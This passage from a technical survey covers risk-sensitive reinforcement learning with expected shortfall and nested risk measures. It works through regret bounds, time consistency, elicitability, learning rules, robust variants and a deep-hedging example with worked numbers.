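Wang and colleagues show that almost any learning method for expected costs can be adapted to optimised certainty equivalents. Before each episode, the method gives an optimistic estimate of the lowest expected final penalty for every v. The agent picks the v with the best overall objective and follows the policy for that v. The agent knows exactly how the threshold changes after each cost, so it only has to learn the original transition probabilities. The regret is at most the method's ordinary regret multiplied by the largest possible penalty, apart from any error in the optimism. When total costs lie between 0 and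 1, the largest possible penalty for ES is 1/(1 − α), or 20 at α = 0.95.

*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) had already given an algorithm for ES and a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm. With S states and A actions, the lower bound is of order √(SAK/(1 − α)), which is only 4.5 times larger at α = 0.95 than at α = 0. The algorithm's regret guarantee matches this bound only if the density of the total cost stays above a fixed positive number, which rules out discrete costs such as those in the running example.

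Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removed this condition without changing the algorithm. Setting v to the largest possible total, 1, always gives an objective of 1. The v that the algorithm picks must look at least as good, so the estimated excess over it is at most 1 − α. An excess between 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its mean, so the excess also has a small variance, apart from estimation error. The earlier proof needed the density condition to establish this. With H steps per episode, Chen's bound is, up to logarithms,

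√(SAK/(1− α)) + (SAHK^{1/4} + S²AH)/(1 − α).

The first term matches the lower bound, but it dominates only after very many episodes. With 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and α = 0.95, that takes about 400 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result also assumes that the agent knows the cost distributions and that there are few enough states for it to count visits to each one.

Wang and colleagues prove regret bounds for some models with very many states. They also show that a policy-gradient version converges to the global minimum when there are finitely many possible totals, although the error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible totals.

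All these bounds concern the ES of an episode's cost. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead studies the ES of the regret, which measures how badly learning can go in an unlucky run.

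## How can risk be evaluated one step at a time?

An agent that minimises the ES of its total cost has to keep track of past costs, and it may abandon its plan if it recalculates halfway. Changing the objective avoids both problems. A nested (or dynamic) risk measure applies an ordinary risk measure ρ at every step, to the next cost plus the risk that remains after it:

V_t(s) = ρ(c + V_{t+1}(s′)), given that the current state is s.

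Here c is the cost of the step and s′ is the next state. No risk remains after the last step.

Suppose a fair coin decides between two branches. On the first, the cost is 0 or 8 with equal chance, and on the second it is always 4. At α = 0.5, ES is the average of the worst half of outcomes. The total cost is 0 with probability 0.25, 4 with probability 0.5 and 8 with probability 0.25, so its worst half is equal parts 8 and 4, and its ES is 6.

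The nested calculation works backwards. After the coin toss, the ES is 8 on the first branch and 4 on the second. Before the toss, the agent faces an even chance of 8 or 4, and the worst half of that is 8, so the nested ES is 8.

### Consistent plans and a harder number

Suppose two plans have the same costs until tomorrow, and in every state tomorrow the first has no more remaining risk than the second. If ρ is monotone, the first plan also has no more nested risk today. An agent that minimises the remaining risk in every state therefore has no reason to change its plan later. Ruszczyński proved in 2010 that only nested measures have this consistency, if the measure is monotone, rises by the amount of any known cost added, and assigns no risk to a cost of zero.

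In the two-step example from the previous section, minimising nested ES leads to the policy that never gambles. The total cost under that policy has an ES of 2, while another policy achieves 1.75.

Nested ES is also harder to interpret. In the coin example, it averages the worst half of the worst half. If a firm incurs two independent copies of the running example's loss one after the other, the nested ES at level 0.95 is 42 + 42 = 84, while the ES of the sum is 52.56. The gap grows with the number of steps. For 252 independent standard normal daily costs, the ES of the total is about 33 and the nested ES is about 520.

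Nested ES can be less cautious than ES computed in a single step. For example, if a coin toss decides which of the two earlier losses occurs, each with an ES of 1, nested ES is 1, but the ES of the mixture is 1.25.

### When nesting makes no difference

For the entropic risk measure, nesting gives the same value as applying the measure directly to the total cost. In the coin example with γ = 0.1, the measure is 4.78 on the first branch and 4 on the second. Applying it again to an even chance of these values gives 4.40, which is also its value for the total cost. Kupper and Schachermayer proved in 2009 that the entropic measures, with the mean as a special case, are essentially the only ones with this property among measures that are monotone, increase by any constant added to the cost, and depend only on the distribution.

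Convex level sets give a weaker kind of consistency. Suppose tomorrow's news will reveal which of several distributions a loss comes from, and its risk will be t in every case. Today's distribution is a mixture of these, so a measure with convex level sets also equals t today. With ES, a firm that holds a reserve of 1.1 against the pair of losses above has too little today but is sure to have enough tomorrow. Weber made this link in 2006, and his theorem implies that, under its conditions, only shortfall risk measures avoid such conflicts.

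Wu, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *Conditional generalized quantiles based on expected utility model and equivalent characterization*, study risk measures that minimise the expected score given what is known at the time. Their scores penalise uncovered losses and idle capital separately, and the class includes expectiles and entropic measures. They prove that if such a measure is at most zero in every state tomorrow, it is at most zero today, and the same holds for "at least zero". Their printed definition reverses the implication, but their proof is for the direction stated here. A position is acceptable in a state if the conditional expectation of ℓ(Y) is at most zero there, where ℓ is the shortfall function. Today's expectation is an average of tomorrow's conditional expectations, so if they are all at most zero, it is too.

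Even with this weaker property, nested risk can differ from the risk of the total. In the coin example, the 0.75-expectile is 6 on the first branch and 4 on the second, which gives a nested value of 5.5, while the 0.75-expectile of the total cost is 5.33.

### Why elicitability does not give an exact recursion

Perhaps a recursion could find the risk of the total if it carried a few more numbers back from each state. A list of summaries of the remaining cost is called Bellman-closed if its values in one state follow from the costs and probabilities of the next step and the list's values in the next states. The mean is Bellman-closed. So is the pair of E[Y] and E[Y²], because if Y′ is the cost that remains after the next step,

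E[(c + Y′)²] = E[c²] + 2E[cY′] + E[Y′²],

and the means and mean squares in the next states determine every term. Variance alone is not, because mixing two next states adds a term that depends on their means.

Rowland and others proved in 2019 that, with discounted costs, a finite list of expected values is Bellman-closed only if it is equivalent to the means of Y, Y² and so on up to some power. Without discounting, E[exp(γY)] is also Bellman-closed, because each cost c multiplies it by exp(γc).

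Elicitability does not guarantee that a risk measure can be evaluated one step at a time. If the first branch of the coin example costs 6 for certain, its 0.75-expectile is still 6, but the expectile of the total becomes 5.5 instead of 5.33. The branch expectiles are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those values can give the correct total in both. Having convex level sets only constrains a risk measure on mixtures of distributions with equal values, but a recursion also has to mix distributions with different values.

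ES has the same problem. Replacing the first branch with a certain loss of 8 leaves that branch's ES at 8 but raises the ES of the total from 6 to 8. Bäuerle and Ott's method computes the ES of the total correctly because it keeps track of the expected excess over every one of infinitely many thresholds.

### Learning rules for measures with their own score

An agent that works step by step with a finite list of summaries therefore usually has to accept the nested objective. Elicitability makes that objective much easier to learn, because the remaining risk in a state minimises a conditional expected score and each observed transition supplies one outcome to score, c + V(s′). Without a score, the agent would have to simulate many transitions from every visited state and average the worst outcomes.

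If there are few states and the measure is elicitable on its own, a table of estimates is enough. Q-learning stores a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the remaining risk if the agent takes action a now and the best available actions afterwards. After each transition, the target is y = c + the smallest Q(s′, a′) in the next state. The identification function then gives the update, just as it did for losses that arrive one at a time. With d = y − Q(s, a) and step size η, the rules are:

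| Measure | Change in Q(s, a) | Change for d = 4, η = 0.1 | Change for d = −4, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | ηd | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.95-expectile | 0.95ηd if d > 0, otherwise 0.05ηd | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Entropic, γ = 0.1 | η(exp(γd) − 1)/γ | +0.49 | −0.33 |
| Shortfall measure | ηℓ(d) | depends on ℓ | depends on ℓ |

Shen and others proposed Q-learning of this kind for shortfall measures in 2014. Marzban, Delage and Li later adapted the idea to nested expectiles with continuous states.

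### Nested expected shortfall with neural networks

ES needs a second number in every state. Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022), in *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it conditionally elicitable, because it has a score once VaR is part of the report. They use the joint score with h(e) = 1/(e + C), where the constant C keeps e + C positive even if some costs are negative. One neural network estimates VaR in each state, and another estimates the gap between ES and VaR. The second network can only output positive numbers, so the ES estimate never falls below the VaR estimate. Training alternates between estimating risk and improving the policy:

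1. Simulate complete episodes under the current policy.
2. For each transition, compute the target c + V(s′), using an older, frozen copy of the networks for V(s′). In the last period the target is just c.
3. Adjust both networks to lower the average joint score of their estimates against these targets. Refresh the frozen copy from time to time.
4. After several rounds, simulate new episodes to improve the policy. For each transition whose target exceeds the estimated VaR, make the chosen action less likely, in proportion to the excess divided by 1 − α.
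5. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

The algorithm uses the VaR estimate in the score and then as the threshold in step 4. Only about a 1 − α share of transitions affects the policy, so the algorithm simulates 1/(1 − α) times as many episodes for that step, or 20 times as many at α = 0.95.

The policy update is approximate because the algorithm omits a term of the exact gradient. This term measures how the policy changes the risk in later states, counting only those that the agent reaches through tail outcomes. Coache and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy, some networks can estimate nested ES as accurately as desired, but they do not prove that training finds them. An error in one period's estimate also shifts the targets for the previous period, so errors can accumulate over a long episode.

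The experiments from 2022 were small. In a trading problem with five periods, the method took about half as long to train as an earlier algorithm that simulated extra transitions from every state, and it found similar policies except at extreme prices. In portfolio problems with 12 or 24 periods, the agent moved money into less volatile stocks when α was higher. Raising α did little for the worst final outcomes when the agent had to stay fully invested in risky assets, but it improved them once a risk-free asset was available.

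The method also covers weighted averages of ES at several levels, with one more network for each additional level.

### Allowing for a wrong model

An agent trained in a simulator may face different probabilities in practice. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2025) therefore replaces each one-step risk measure with its largest value over all distributions within a distance ε of the simulated one. The distance used is the Wasserstein distance of order 2, which is the root-mean-square difference between the two distributions' quantiles.

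For ES, the worst distribution raises every loss in the top 1 − α share by the same amount, and the result is

robust ES = ES + ε/√(1 − α).

In the running example with ε = 1, this is 42 + 4.47, or about 46.5. A constant ε adds the same surcharge to every policy, so the best policy does not change. This also holds for other coherent distortion measures.

To get a different policy, Coache and Jaimungal also require the alternative distributions to have the same mean and variance as the original. The worst case now depends on the shape of the distribution. Once ε is large enough, it no longer depends on ε, and robust ES becomes

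mean + √(α/(1 − α)) × standard deviation.

In the running example this is 46.0 for every ε above 4.3.

This version is not monotone, contrary to a lemma in the paper. For example, a position that gains 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing can never lose money, but with α = 0.95 and ε = 4.1 its robust ES is about 12, compared with 0 for holding nothing. The consistency of nested plans and the paper's proof that suitable networks exist both rely on monotonicity.

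The algorithm has to estimate the whole distribution of c + V(s′), because how far it moves each target towards the worst case depends on the target's rank. One network learns the distribution function using a strictly consistent score for whole distributions, and another estimates the mean. The moved targets then enter the joint score as before.

Coache and Jaimungal tested the algorithm on portfolios of eight stocks, using prices from a simulator they had fitted to market data. As ε grew, the portfolio moved towards equal shares in all eight stocks. The ES levels were 0.1 and 0.2, so the agent averaged the worst 90 or 80 per cent of outcomes, which is far more than the tail. The results do not show how the portfolios perform when prices follow a different model, which is the situation robustness is meant to protect against. Coache and Jaimungal say that convergence guarantees for such algorithms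 remain an open challenge.

### A year of daily hedging

*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (Zhang and Godin, 2026) applies nested ES to a much longer problem. Deep hedging trains a neural network to trade so that its gains offset losses on a financial contract. In the paper's example, a trader has sold a one-year option on a basket of four American bank stocks. The option pays the amount by which the basket's value exceeds 100 dollars at the end of the year, and its initial price is about 12 dollars. The trader can adjust the holdings on each of 252 days, at a cost of 0.1 per cent of the value traded.

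The joint score is hard to minimise over so many steps because nested risk accumulates to more than 100 dollars and the score flattens as its argument grows. With h(e) = 1/(e + C), its curvature in e at the true ES is 1/(e + C)², which is 0.04 when e + C is 5 but only 0.00005 when it is 137. Zhang and Godin therefore divide the year into blocks and train them from last to first. They add a constant to each block's targets to keep the targets positive but small. This shifts ES by the same constant, so the best actions do not change. They also give every day its own pair of networks. Without the constants, or with one network for the whole year, training tended to diverge.

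They compared six versions of the joint score at four levels of α, and also used the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula to train a policy at each level to minimise the ES of the total cost. The table shows the ES of the final hedging loss, in dollars, over 10,000 simulated years, calculated at the same α used for training. The last two columns use h(e) = 1/(e + C) and h(e) = 1/(1 + e + C)².

| Level | Trained on total cost | Nested, first score | Nested, second score |
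|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 3.76 | 4.57 | 4.31 |
| 95% | 4.16 | 4.89 | 5.32 |
| 97.5% | 4.81 | 6.59 | 6.75 |
| 99% | 9.42 | 10.97 | 8.81 |

As expected, training on the total cost usually gives the lower ES of the total. The exception at 99 per cent is weak evidence about nesting, because training went badly for both objectives at that level. The total-cost policies trained at 95 and 97.5 per cent have a 99 per cent ES of 5.26 and 5.36, well below the 9.42 of the one trained at 99 per cent.

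The three scores whose h falls more slowly gave better hedges at α = 95 and 97.5 per cent, and the other three did better at 92.5 and 99 per cent. Zhang and Godin attribute this to how strongly each score reacts to extreme losses. But as α rises, the advantage switches between the two groups twice, and they used only one random seed, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

Nested policies did better when Zhang and Godin tested the one-year policies on options with less time to run. With six months left, the 95% ES was 3.64 for the nested policy with the first score and 4.35 for the total-cost policy. With ten months left, the total-cost policy still had a slightly lower ES, at 4.16 against 4.34. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the total-cost policy, because the state omits the trader's accumulated gains and losses, which only that policy needs.

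The networks also understated the risk. At 95 per cent, they estimated a nested ES of 137 dollars with the first score, while a check that simulated extra transitions gave 150. With the second score, the figures were 108 and 154. The ES of the total cost under the total-cost policy was about 16 dollars, before counting the money received for the option. The nested figure is more than eight times as large, so it would make little sense as a capital requirement for an option that sells for 12 dollars, even though minimising it produces a workable hedge.
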